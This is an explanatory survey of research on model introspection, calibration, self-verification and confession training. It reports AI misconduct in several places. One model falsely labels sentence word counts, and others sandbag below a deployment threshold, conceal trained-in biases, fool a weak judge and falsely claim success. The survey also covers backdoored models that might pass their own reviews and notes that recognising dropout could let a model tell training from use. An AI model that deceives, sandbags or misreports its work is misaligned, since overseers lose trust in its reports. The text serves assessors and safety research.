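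A control question whose answer is obviously "no" can hide a push towards "yes". If the probability of "yes" starts at 0.1 per cent, adding 2 to the log-odds raises it only to about 0.7 per cent. An experimenter who counted answers would probably see no change and wrongly conclude that there was no push. When Lindsey injected concepts while asking unrelated questions, "yes" did not become more common. That is reassuring, but measuring the log-odds would be a stricter test.

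*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could detect injections into its activations. In the most favourable setting, it seemed to do so with 97.3 per cent accuracy, after an adjustment for its usual preference for "no". The injection raised the log-odds of "yes" by 3.19 when the model was asked about an injection, and by 3.22 when it was asked a factual question whose answer was plainly "no", such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. The two increases were almost identical across 40 combinations of layer and strength (a correlation of 0.999). The injection therefore made "yes" more likely whichever question was asked, and the 97.3 per cent accuracy was not evidence of introspection.

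The team then set tasks in which a general push towards "yes" would not help. They injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. The model was right up to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. It could also tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, with up to 83 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It could do both only when the injection was in an early layer. The same small model that failed the yes-or-no test therefore had usable information about where its activations had changed.

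The push towards "yes" varies between models. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated concept injection with 821 concepts in two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Injection made these models less likely to say "yes" to plain factual questions but more likely to say it when asked about injected thoughts. Even in trials where the model finally answered "no", the odds of "yes" in its middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection.

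The results were less clear when the control questions were worded more like the real one. At one setting, Qwen said in 29 per cent of trials that it detected that the researcher had given it the feeling of having hands. It also said "yes" in 16.3 per cent of trials when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Lederman and Mahowald still found some layers where "yes" was more common for the real question than for any of these controls, and they base their case for introspection on those layers.

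### The case for real access

If a model's answers reflect more than a tendency to say "yes", some part of the network should respond to injections and control the answer. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for such a mechanism in Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, using 500 concepts. At the setting they used most, the model detected about 39 per cent of the injections, with no false alarms. A "yes" is therefore strong evidence of an injection, but if half of all trials contain one, a "no" lowers the chance only from 50 to about 38 per cent.

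The team found a group of features, which they call gates, that normally push the model towards answering "no". An injection activates many weaker features in earlier layers, and these suppress the gates. When the team kept the injection but reset the gates to their normal level, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. Suppressing the gates therefore helps cause the model to report the injection.

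Another result is hard to explain by a single "yes" direction in the activations. For pairs of concepts A and B, the team injected A minus B, then B minus A. If a single direction were responsible, at most one of these opposite injections could produce a "yes". Both did in 23.3 per cent of pairs made from concepts the model detected easily.

This ability to answer "yes" selectively came from post-training. The pretrained version of Gemma reported an injection in 42.3 per cent of control trials, about as often as when there was one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, supervised fine-tuning didn't help, but after direct preference optimisation the detection rate exceeded the false-alarm rate by 9.8 percentage points.

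Post-training may also hide some of the ability by teaching models to deny having thoughts. When Macar's team removed the direction in Gemma's activations that causes refusals, detection of weaker injections rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 per cent. An ordinary assistant's denial may therefore partly reflect how its developer trained it to talk about itself.

Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, used two meaningless disturbances because the meaning of an injected concept can leak into the answer. Dropout sets a random selection of the activations to zero, and Gaussian noise adds a small random number to each. They disturbed the activations for one of two sentences and asked eight open models, with 8 to 36 billion parameters, which sentence it was. Every model reached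 about 80 per cent accuracy or better once the disturbance was strong enough, and most reached 100 per cent.

To check whether the models would pick the disturbed sentence whatever the question, the team asked easy questions about content instead, such as which sentence was about animals, while disturbing one sentence at random. The models still answered at least 95 per cent of these questions correctly over a wide range of disturbance strengths, so their choice depended on the question.

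Identifying the kind of disturbance was much harder. Qwen3-32B nearly always answered "dropout", and when the disturbance was noise, it was right only 14.5 per cent of the time even at the highest strength. When the team renamed the options "masking" and "jitter", the model identified the noise 86.7 per cent of the time. Most of the other models did not improve steadily as the disturbance grew stronger.

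After pretraining alone, Olmo3.1-32B could locate disturbances better than chance, but when Fornasiere's team asked it the yes-or-no question of whether there was a disturbance, its accuracy was at chance. A model can locate a disturbance by comparing two sentences, but it needs some standard for normal activations to answer yes or no. The first result therefore need not conflict with Macar's finding that detection comes from post-training.

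### Noticing without knowing what

Models that detect an injected concept often misidentify it. In Lederman and Mahowald's tests, Qwen3-235B detected 53.9 per cent of injections at its best layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9 per cent of trials at any layer. It made 4,733 wrong guesses that named a specific concept, and 74.8 per cent of them were "apple". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21.3 per cent.

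The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If the models had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, such as "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect only that something is unusual, and that when they name the right concept, it is because the injection has made that word more likely to come out.

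Their other experiments support this. Including the injected word earlier in the conversation raised how often Qwen named it correctly by up to 17.7 percentage points, but raised how often Qwen noticed the injection by at most 11.4. Correct naming also dropped sharply when the researchers stopped the injection before the model began its reply. Macar and colleagues likewise found that noticing and naming depend on largely separate parts of the network.

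*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) questions whether noticing a change to its activations means that a model is introspecting. It sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The model's report must depend on something that nobody could get from the input alone, and the model must represent something about its own state rather than merely react to it. A simple program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activation values grew too large could pass an injection test, but nobody would say it was observing its own thoughts.

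Some earlier evidence fails the first condition. In a 2025 study by Ji-An and colleagues, models learned from examples to predict labels that the researchers had calculated from the models' own activations. Singh's team trained a simple classifier that saw only the words of each example, and it predicted the labels at least as well as the models did.

Concept injection meets the first condition, because the text is the same whether or not a concept is injected. To test what the models were responding to, Singh's team added trials without injection, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported these trials as injections too. Even when the team offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, neither model could reliably distinguish these trials from real injections.

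A strange prompt also changes a model's activations, so a model that reports something unusual is not entirely wrong. Singh and colleagues accept that a model might really be able to monitor its internal states without knowing where a change came from. But the source matters to an assessor, because an odd prompt is harmless once the conversation ends, while an alteration to the model may affect every user.

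### States that models do not report

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) found no ability in smaller models to notice changes to their own computation. In this benchmark, released in August 2026, a model receives an ordinary test question, has one part of its computation altered, and must say whether anything changed. Sham trials, in which nothing is altered, provide a comparison. Over more than 78,000 measurements on eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, no model did better than chance. In the main set of paired trials, the AUROC was about 0.5007, where guessing gives 0.5.

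The models had information about the alterations that they could have reported. In two of them, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) told altered runs from sham ones with 75.0 and 95.8 per cent accuracy. A model that Ferrara fine-tuned to report such changes was right in all 100 altered trials and all 100 sham trials. Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same answer to the yes-or-no question, but it gave a lower confidence when its computation had been altered (AUROC 0.647).

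These results don't directly contradict those of Fornasiere's team, who disturbed every layer and let the models compare two sentences. Ferrara altered one component at a time, asked about a single run, and used much smaller models than Lederman and Mahowald did. But Ferrara's setup is closer to an assessor's situation, because an assessor testing a suspect model has no undisturbed sentence for comparison.

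*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, November 2026) tested whether models can report an internal state that changes their behavior. Other researchers had found a direction in the activations of open models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other bodily sensations. This doesn't show that the models feel pain. Ferrara added the direction while models answered neutral questions, then asked them what had changed. As a control, Ferrara also showed the same model its altered answer without the added direction, so that anything it could work out from the text alone would not count as access to its internal state.

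Qwen2.5-32B never named the injected pain in 2,880 trials. Continuing to inject the pain direction while the model answered made little difference. At about the strength used in the original research, the five model versions tested named pain in at most 1.9 per cent of trials. Yet a linear probe could distinguish pain from sadness with 98 to 100 per cent accuracy, and the injected state had a large effect on behaviour. When offered a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photographs in 80 to 83 per cent of trials with the pain direction and in 16 to 29 per cent with the sadness direction.

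The other study from November, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, tested how hard it is to locate a disturbance. The team injected a disturbance four times the size of typical activations into OLMo 3 32B at one of nine sentences. They then compared the model's answer about which sentence was altered with that of a linear probe. Guessing would be right 11.1 per cent of the time.

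| Stage of training | Layer altered | Linear probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Finished base model | 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

A probe could easily detect the trace of the injection long before the model could report it. Even before training, with random weights, the probe was right 37.2 per cent of the time. An untrained network isn't examining itself, so the trace comes from how it passes numbers along. A trained model that reports the location may only have learned to output information that was already easy to extract. Rubin and colleagues say this doesn't rule out introspection, but locating a disturbance is weak evidence that a model could explain its reasoning or report other parts of its computation.

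### Where the two sides agree

The two sides disagree more about what to call the measurements than about the measurements themselves. Both accept that an injection leaves information in the activations, and that some models' answers depend on this information under some conditions. Both find that models are much worse at saying what changed than at noticing or locating a change. They also agree that answers to a yes-or-no question are weak evidence without controls, and that results depend heavily on the model, the layer and strength of the injection, and the wording of the prompt.

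Training can greatly improve the reports, as it did for Ferrara's fine-tuned model. Macar's team also trained a single list of numbers to add to Gemma's activations, which raised detection by about 75 percentage points on concepts not used in the training, with no false alarms. Macar and colleagues take this to mean that ordinary prompts bring out only part of an ability the model already has. Singh and colleagues avoid using fine-tuned models as evidence because the training may have created a new mechanism for that one task. The improved scores fit both explanations, so deciding between them requires examining the network.

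### Why an injected signal is not a fault

None of these experiments tested whether a model could notice a planted backdoor, and there are good reasons to expect that to be harder. An injection adds something to the network that its weights were trained without. The result doesn't fit the rest of the conversation, and the models are probably responding to this mismatch. A backdoor, by contrast, is part of the weights. Training has adjusted the later layers to work with the activations it produces, so the model may not detect anything unusual. In one of the studies of finished models described earlier, a trigger made a harmful request produce activations much like those of a harmless one.

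Another difference is that Lindsey's injections were active while the model answered the question. When a backdoor's trigger is absent, the model has no unusual state to detect.

Even if a model noticed an unusual internal state, it would also have to recognise that state as a fault. Unusual activations can also come from an odd prompt or a rare subject. A model that outputs "apple" when the injected concept was "bread" can't be relied on to distinguish a security hole from an unfamiliar programming language. Ferrara's pain experiment is the closest of these studies to a real fault, because the hidden state made a model choose to delete a user's files, and the model didn't report it.

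Giving a model better access to its own computation might not always help the assessor. Developers sometimes use dropout during training and usually switch it off afterwards. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that a model that can recognise dropout could tell training from ordinary use, regardless of the prompt, and behave differently in each.

An assessor who has the weights could read the activations with a probe instead of asking the model. In Ferrara's and Rubin's experiments, probes worked far better than asking, but the researchers trained them on labelled examples, which someone looking for an unknown backdoor doesn't have.

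## Whether a model finds the errors in its own answers

A model can check its own answer without access to its activations, because the answer is text it can reread. This differs from reporting changes to its own computation, which the eight open models that Ferrara tested couldn't do.

Checking an answer involves three skills that researchers can measure separately: estimating how likely the answer is to be right (calibration), finding an error, and repairing it. A well-calibrated model may correctly estimate that programs of a certain kind fail one time in five, yet be unable to find the error in a particular program. A model that finds the error may still be unable to repair it.

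### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its answers with a stated confidence of *p* are right with probability *p*:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{stated confidence} = p) = p$$

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare this to weather forecasting. It rains on about 70 per cent of the days when a calibrated forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain. The table shows invented results for a model that answered 1,000 questions and got 800 right.

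| Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 80% | 300 | 225 | 75% |
| 95% | 600 | 525 | 87.5% |

This model is calibrated when it gives a confidence of 50 per cent and overconfident when it gives 80 or 95. Expected calibration error, a common summary, averages the gaps and weights each one by its share of the answers:

$$0.1 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 5 + 0.6 \times 7.5 = 6 \text{ percentage points}$$

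*CALIBER* (2026) points out that a model can be well calibrated on average and still fail to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If a model got 800 of 1,000 answers right and gave every answer a confidence of 80 per cent, its calibration error would be zero, but nobody could tell from the scores which 200 answers were wrong.

The Brier score takes both problems into account. For each answer, it squares the difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and averages the results. A lower score is better. The model that always gives 80 per cent scores 0.16, while one that gave 100 per cent to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one would score 0.

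### How confident recent models are

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites 2022 work by Kadavath and colleagues as showing that models can express calibrated confidence when asked in a suitable way. Post-training may undo some of this calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts showing that the pretrained GPT-4 model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and they contrast pretrained models with those that have been through reinforcement learning.

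ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each, and asked for a confidence score with every answer. Some questions were about mathematics or moving objects. Others were practically impossible to answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always gave a confidence of 25 per cent would have a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, the same as a model that claims to be certain every time and is wrong on 37 per cent of the questions.

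Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both scoring 0.103. The one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

A newer model can still be badly overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of AI systems that answer questions, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was about 98 per cent confident in its answers on average, but only about 82 per cent of them were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 had confidence closer to its actual accuracy.

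Models seem to judge their own answers better when they reason before answering. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), the average correlation between stated confidence and the actual chance of being right was 0.94 for five reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. But overconfidence grew as the tasks became harder, which is when users would most need reliable confidence scores.

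Results for models that also process images are mixed. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning usually made the probabilities these models assigned to their answers less well calibrated, but that how often a model repeated the same answer over several tries became a better guide to whether it was right.

### Why a guess pays

Suppose a model's best answer to a question has a 30 per cent chance of being right. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, guessing earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Wrong answers lose no points, so a model that always guesses will score at least as well as an otherwise identical one that admits when it's unsure. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined were graded this way. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they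 may end up favouring models that guess.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is right and *t* the confidence below which the model ought to abstain. If a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a guess earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The average score for answering is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the 2025 preprint misprints it as 2), and the average score is 4*p* − 3. An answer with a 90 per cent chance of being right earns 0.6 points on average, and one with a 60 per cent chance loses 0.6. At exactly 75 per cent, guessing earns zero on average, the same as abstaining.

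In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this by putting 4,326 short factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with the grading explained in the prompt. The models abstained more often when the penalty for errors was larger, but not often enough. With penalties equivalent to 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by always answering "I don't know".

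In a simple self-check, the model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. This reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced the number of right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the prompt stated the grading rule, a version of the check improved every model's score at every penalty.

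Comparing a model's answers to the same question is a sensible way to check obscure facts. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Rereading a wrong date is unlikely to help a model that never learned the right one, but if the model is guessing, a second attempt will probably produce a different date.

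The incentive also exists in training. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found that rewarding a model only for correct answers in reinforcement learning often made its calibration worse. When they also had the model state its confidence and included a Brier score in the reward, both accuracy and calibration improved.

### A self-check on 1,000 answers

Finding particular errors is harder than estimating how many there are. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) reported that models struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and *Are You Sure?* (2023) reported that their performance got worse when they tried.

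A model can make its answers worse by checking them. In an invented example, a model gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and then checks them all. The check flags 60 of the 200 wrong answers and 80 of the 800 right ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Right answers | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The check is three times as likely to flag a wrong answer as a right one, but more than half of its 140 flags are false alarms. It also misses 140 errors, so 16 per cent of the 860 answers that pass are wrong, compared with 20 per cent of all answers before the check. Passing is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right.

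Suppose the model rewrites every flagged answer. If it corrects half of the 60 wrong ones and spoils half of the 80 right ones, it gains 30 right answers and loses 40, so accuracy falls from 80 to 79 per cent. For accuracy not to fall at this repair rate, the model could spoil no more than 30 of the 80 right answers.

### The self-correction blind spot

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to fix it, or because it has the knowledge but doesn't use it. To separate these explanations, *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested 14 open models without reasoning training on the same errors, placed once in the user's message and once in the model's own unfinished reply, which the model then continued. In one example, the model corrected the claim that 1 + 1 is 3 when it came from the user, but stopped writing without correcting it when the claim was in its own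 reply.

Tsui defines the blind spot as

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}$$

The average blind spot was 64.5 per cent. At that rate, a model that reaches the right answer in 80 per cent of cases when the error is the user's does so in only about 28 per cent when the error is its own.

Tsui traces the problem to post-training data, which consists mostly of polished answers. In several ordinary fine-tuning datasets, the typical example contained no words that might introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two datasets generated by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average, and fine-tuning one 8-billion-parameter model on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced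 it by 76.0 per cent. Models already trained to reason had little or no blind spot. Since every test case contained an error, these results don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

Tsui had inserted these errors on purpose. Models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of the errors they had made themselves and left uncorrected when these were shown to them as someone else's work. They may have lacked the knowledge to recognise some of the rest.

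### Errors that look right to the model that made them

*Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes having the model review its answer in a new session, where it reads the answer as text from an outside source. This might reduce the blind spot Tsui describes, but it can't give the model knowledge it lacks.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested six open models that answer questions about medical images. When the models judged their own answers in a fresh session, they accepted an average of 71.0 per cent of the wrong ones. The models then judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors than those of the other models. Adjusted for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high for a model's own errors. At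 those ratios, a model that accepts half of another model's wrong answers would accept 70 to 90 per cent of its own.

Hiding the answer and having the model solve the problem again didn't help much, because the new answer matched or was compatible with the original error in 79.0 per cent of cases. When the models used their own verdicts to revise their answers over five rounds, they corrected only 1.5 to 5.9 per cent of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset.

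Asking the model a narrower question worked better. The team asked it to name one visible detail that would distinguish its answer from an alternative, then to look for that detail in the image without seeing either answer. In an early test, this caught 23.9 per cent of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but it also rejected 12.1 per cent of the right ones.

These models had about 4 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may read medical images better. But size alone may not solve the problem, since *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were not consistently better at checking their own answers.

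### Agents that test their own work

A coding agent can check its program by running it as well as by rereading it. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten models working as agents that complete tasks by typing commands. Each model attempted 89 tasks three times. AI judges identified when the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then recreated the agent's work at that point in a fresh environment and ran the task's official test, whose result the agent never saw. This let them compare the agent's own checks with the official result.

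The agents checked their solutions in 99.5 per cent of runs, but the checks were often inadequate.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First solution right | 12.0% | 49.2% | 49.2% | 31.9% |
| Wrong solutions exposed by the first checks | 69.8% | 49.6% | 57.8% | 61.4% |
| Exposed errors repaired by the end | 23.7% | 75.5% | 71.2% | 49.4% |
| Solution right when the checks found no error | 29.8% | 64.2% | 67.3% | 51.5% |
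| Final solution right | 26.6% | 78.7% | 77.5% | 57.3% |

Finding errors and repairing them are different skills. Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest model, found a larger share of its errors than GPT-5.5 did, perhaps because its errors were more obvious, but it repaired far fewer of them. When its checks found no errors, the solution was still wrong about 70 per cent of the time, largely because 88 per cent of its first solutions were wrong.

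When a check found an error, the solution was wrong 92.7 per cent of the time on average. An agent's report of an error is therefore much more trustworthy than its report that everything works.

The table understates what the best agents achieve, because the exposure rates cover only the first round of checks. GPT-5.5 exposed errors in that round and eventually repaired them in about 37 per cent of its wrong first solutions. Its final accuracy implies that it corrected at least 58 per cent of those solutions, so it must have fixed many others later. However, the judges counted an error as exposed if it was visible in a command's output, even if the agent overlooked it, so agents may not have noticed some of the errors they failed to repair.

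Training can improve a model's ability to find errors in its own answers. Luo and colleagues had a weaker model write the first solution and a stronger one check and repair it, then trained the weaker model on the successful examples. Qwen3.5-27B's final accuracy rose from 46.4 to 63.3 per cent. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that small models became much more accurate at checking their own solutions after being trained to do so.

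### Why outside checks work better

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* recommends using outside feedback when available, and cites other work in which running code, searching the web and using calculators helped models correct themselves. These checks supply information that the model didn't produce. In one of Luo and colleagues' examples, an agent had to complete a proof that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n*. It wrote a proof that looked complete, then ran it through a program that checks each step. The program rejected line 13 and showed which two expressions didn't match, and the agent fixed the proof. If the agent had only reread its work, it might well have repeated the faulty reasoning.

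Suppose an outside test of the same 1,000 answers flags 90 per cent of the wrong ones and 1 per cent of the right ones. It flags 188 answers, 180 of them wrong, and misses 20 wrong answers. An answer that passes has a 2.5 per cent chance of being wrong, compared with 16 per cent after the self-check.

But an outside check can find only the faults it tests for. The agents in Luo's study ran real commands in a real environment, yet only about half of the solutions that passed their checks were right. The agents had chosen the checks themselves, and some were very narrow, such as confirming that a file existed when its contents could still be wrong. The official tests were more informative because someone else had written them to cover the whole task. Web sources have a further weakness, since an attacker may have planted false information in them.

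### When the model itself is poisoned

None of these experiments tested whether a model with a backdoor could find the errors the backdoor causes in its own answers, but there are good reasons to doubt that it could. Suppose a trigger makes a coding assistant write a program with a security hole. If the assistant reviews the program in the same conversation, the trigger is still in its context and may affect the review. If the assistant writes the tests, it may leave out the one that would reveal the hole.

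Checking the program in a new session without the trigger may work better, because the backdoor should then be inactive. But the program itself might contain the trigger, for instance a file path containing a certain company's name, as in the experiment by Hu and colleagues. An attacker could also train the model to approve programs with that hole whether or not the trigger is present.

The closest thing to a test of whether a model finds the errors in its own answers is the model with 52 hidden biases. It never reported one when it reviewed its answers without an adapter, so its review was useless to an assessor. Its builders had trained it to conceal the biases, however, so it may have noticed them without reporting them.

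An assessor should therefore have a different model review the answers, preferably one from another supplier, because two models built on the same base may inherit the same backdoor. Computer code also needs a security analyser and tests that the suspect model didn't write. Before relying on any reviewer, the assessor can insert known errors into some answers and count how many of these errors, and how many correct answers, the reviewer flags.

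## Whether a model admits misconduct

A model can have information about a fault in its work and still not report it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a case in which a user asks GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. In its chain of thought, the model writes that exact counts are hard to guarantee and that it should approximate. It then puts "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, as if it had counted.

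A model that had miscounted could have written the same letter, so the user couldn't tell which had happened. But a model that misses its errors needs better checks, while one that already has the information needs training to report it.

### Admissions left to chance

Ordinary training may not determine whether a model admits failure. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained models on a puzzle that involves combining four numbers to reach a target. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned from examples to say when its attempt had failed. They then ran reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct solutions, and repeated the run 20 times.

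The 20 finished models were about equally good at the puzzle, solving 34 to 49 per cent of the problems. But the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26 to 90 per cent. Ten admitted failure more often than the starting model, and ten less often. Depending on the run, the model falsely claimed success in 9 to 28 per cent of its failures. In a set of 19 models with 7 billion parameters each, the range was 2 to 59 per cent.

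Small random differences during training could change how often a model admitted its failures. The team saved one training run halfway through and continued it ten times, changing only the random choices the model made from then on. The ten resulting models admitted between 11 and 88 per cent of their failures, the widest spread in eight such tests. In another experiment, the team changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which affects only rounding errors, and the rate varied from 19 to 85 per cent. A developer who retrains a model and gets the same test scores therefore can't assume that it will admit failures as often as before.

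Feng and colleagues could not tell whether a model that did not admit an error had detected it. They found that the models nearly always reached a point in their text where an admission could begin, but differed in whether one followed. Inserting the paragraph break that came before admissions in the training examples made admissions more frequent and more consistent. Also adding a message that the answer was wrong did not increase consistency further. In this format, at least, a lack of evidence that the answer was wrong was not the main obstacle to admitting it.

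The team also trained models on a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question." When the training included no rule for when to use the phrase, its frequency ranged from 0 to 90 per cent across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use it, 19 of 20 models followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. This suggests that developers who want reliable admissions have to train for them explicitly.

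### A separate reward for honesty

OpenAI's confessions, published in December 2025, do this by giving honesty its own reward. The method works as follows:

1. The model answers a request, and the training system scores the answer for correctness, helpfulness, safety and other qualities.
2. A system message asks the model for a report on that answer.
3. The model lists the instructions and goals that the answer should have met, including implied ones, and explains whether it met each of them. It also lists any uncertainties and difficult judgement calls.
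4. A separate reward model scores the report for honesty. It checks whether the list is complete, whether the analysis is accurate and whether the report covers the uncertainties.
5. The training algorithm applies the first score only to the answer and the second only to the report.

A model that cheated in its answer therefore keeps any reward from the cheating and earns more by admitting it. When OpenAI asked for a confession about the letter, the model reported that it had not met the word counts.

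Confession training rewards confessions separately from ordinary answers, but Dietz and colleagues point out that it changes the same weights that produce those answers, so in theory it could make those answers worse. Their own reviewing adapter avoids this problem.

### What GPT-5 Thinking confessed

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks that were designed to provoke misbehaviour and differed from those in its training. Averaged across the tests, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of all cases, including those where it followed its instructions.

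OpenAI defines this figure as a share of all cases, not of the model's violations. The model would have failed to admit 8.8 per cent of its violations if it broke an instruction in half of all cases, and 44 per cent if it broke one in only a tenth.

The DeepLearning.AI article *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives a fuller breakdown for five tests of whether a model hallucinates (states made-up facts).

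| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The four figures add up to only 95.3 per cent, and the article doesn't account for the rest. Taken at face value, they mean the model confessed to about 93 per cent of its hallucinations, but also confessed falsely after about 21 per cent of its sound answers. In these tests, 78 per cent of the confessions were correct, because almost half of the answers contained a hallucination. If only 1 answer in 100 did, about 4 per cent of confessions would be correct at the same rates.

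How often the model confessed varied with the kind of misbehaviour. The same article reports that in 11 of 12 tests, the model confessed at least half the time when it misbehaved. In the remaining test, it confessed less than half the time.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) compared a model's reports from before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had behaved well, the training made little difference to its reports. When it had behaved badly, it was much more likely after the training to name the instruction it had broken and give the bad behaviour as the reason, whereas before the training it more often said it was unsure.

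Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, was an exception. The model read that OpenAI would not deploy it if it scored above 50 per cent. After training, it seemed to confess to sandbagging less often. In most of the cases where it seemed not to confess, it admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it was trying to stay below the threshold. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline. For an assessor they are serious omissions, because the model's reason for answering wrongly distinguishes sandbagging from an ordinary mistake.

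### Whether honesty is the easiest way to earn the reward

A model that can trick the system that scores its answers might also trick the one that scores its confessions. Barak and colleagues accept this, but argue that honesty is still the easiest way to earn the confession reward. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a programming task and a 50 per cent chance of passing the tests by cheating, so cheating earns more on average. To earn the confession reward, the model only has to show how it cheated, which may be easy.

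Let *a* be the probability that the judge accepts a true admission and *d* the probability that it accepts a false denial. If both earn the same reward when accepted, honesty pays whenever

$$a > d$$

If the judge accepts half of all false denials, a model gets more reward on average by admitting a fault than by denying it, as long as the judge accepts more than half of true admissions. Barak and colleagues expect this acceptance rate, *a*, to be high because the judge only has to check for the fault the model admitted, whereas checking a denial means looking for every fault the answer might contain.

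OpenAI tested the argument with a deliberately weak judge, which was bad at counting words and scored both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to fool this judge with false word counts in its answers. During the same training, its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all its violations. This is good evidence that the argument holds when a fault is obvious once somebody points it out.

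A model still can't confess to a fault it has no information about. OpenAI attributes almost all the missed violations to ambiguous instructions or to mistakes the model hadn't detected. Better incentives won't prevent these misses, and an assessor should expect confessions to have the same weaknesses as a model's checks on its own answers.

A commenter on the post by Barak, Wu and colleagues agrees that confessions could expose blatant cheating by current models, but worries about faults that people would struggle to notice. With such faults, a model may learn to report what a person would conclude from the visible signs, even if its network contains better information.

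Other comments refer to a thought experiment about an AI system that guards a diamond. A thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens. People who see only the camera image rate the result as good, so training can teach the system to report that the diamond is safe whenever the picture looks right. In the formula, if the judge accepts 99 per cent of false denials because it can't see the fault (*d* = 0.99), but only 90 per cent of true admissions because the explanation is complicated (*a* = 0.9), denial earns more reward on average.

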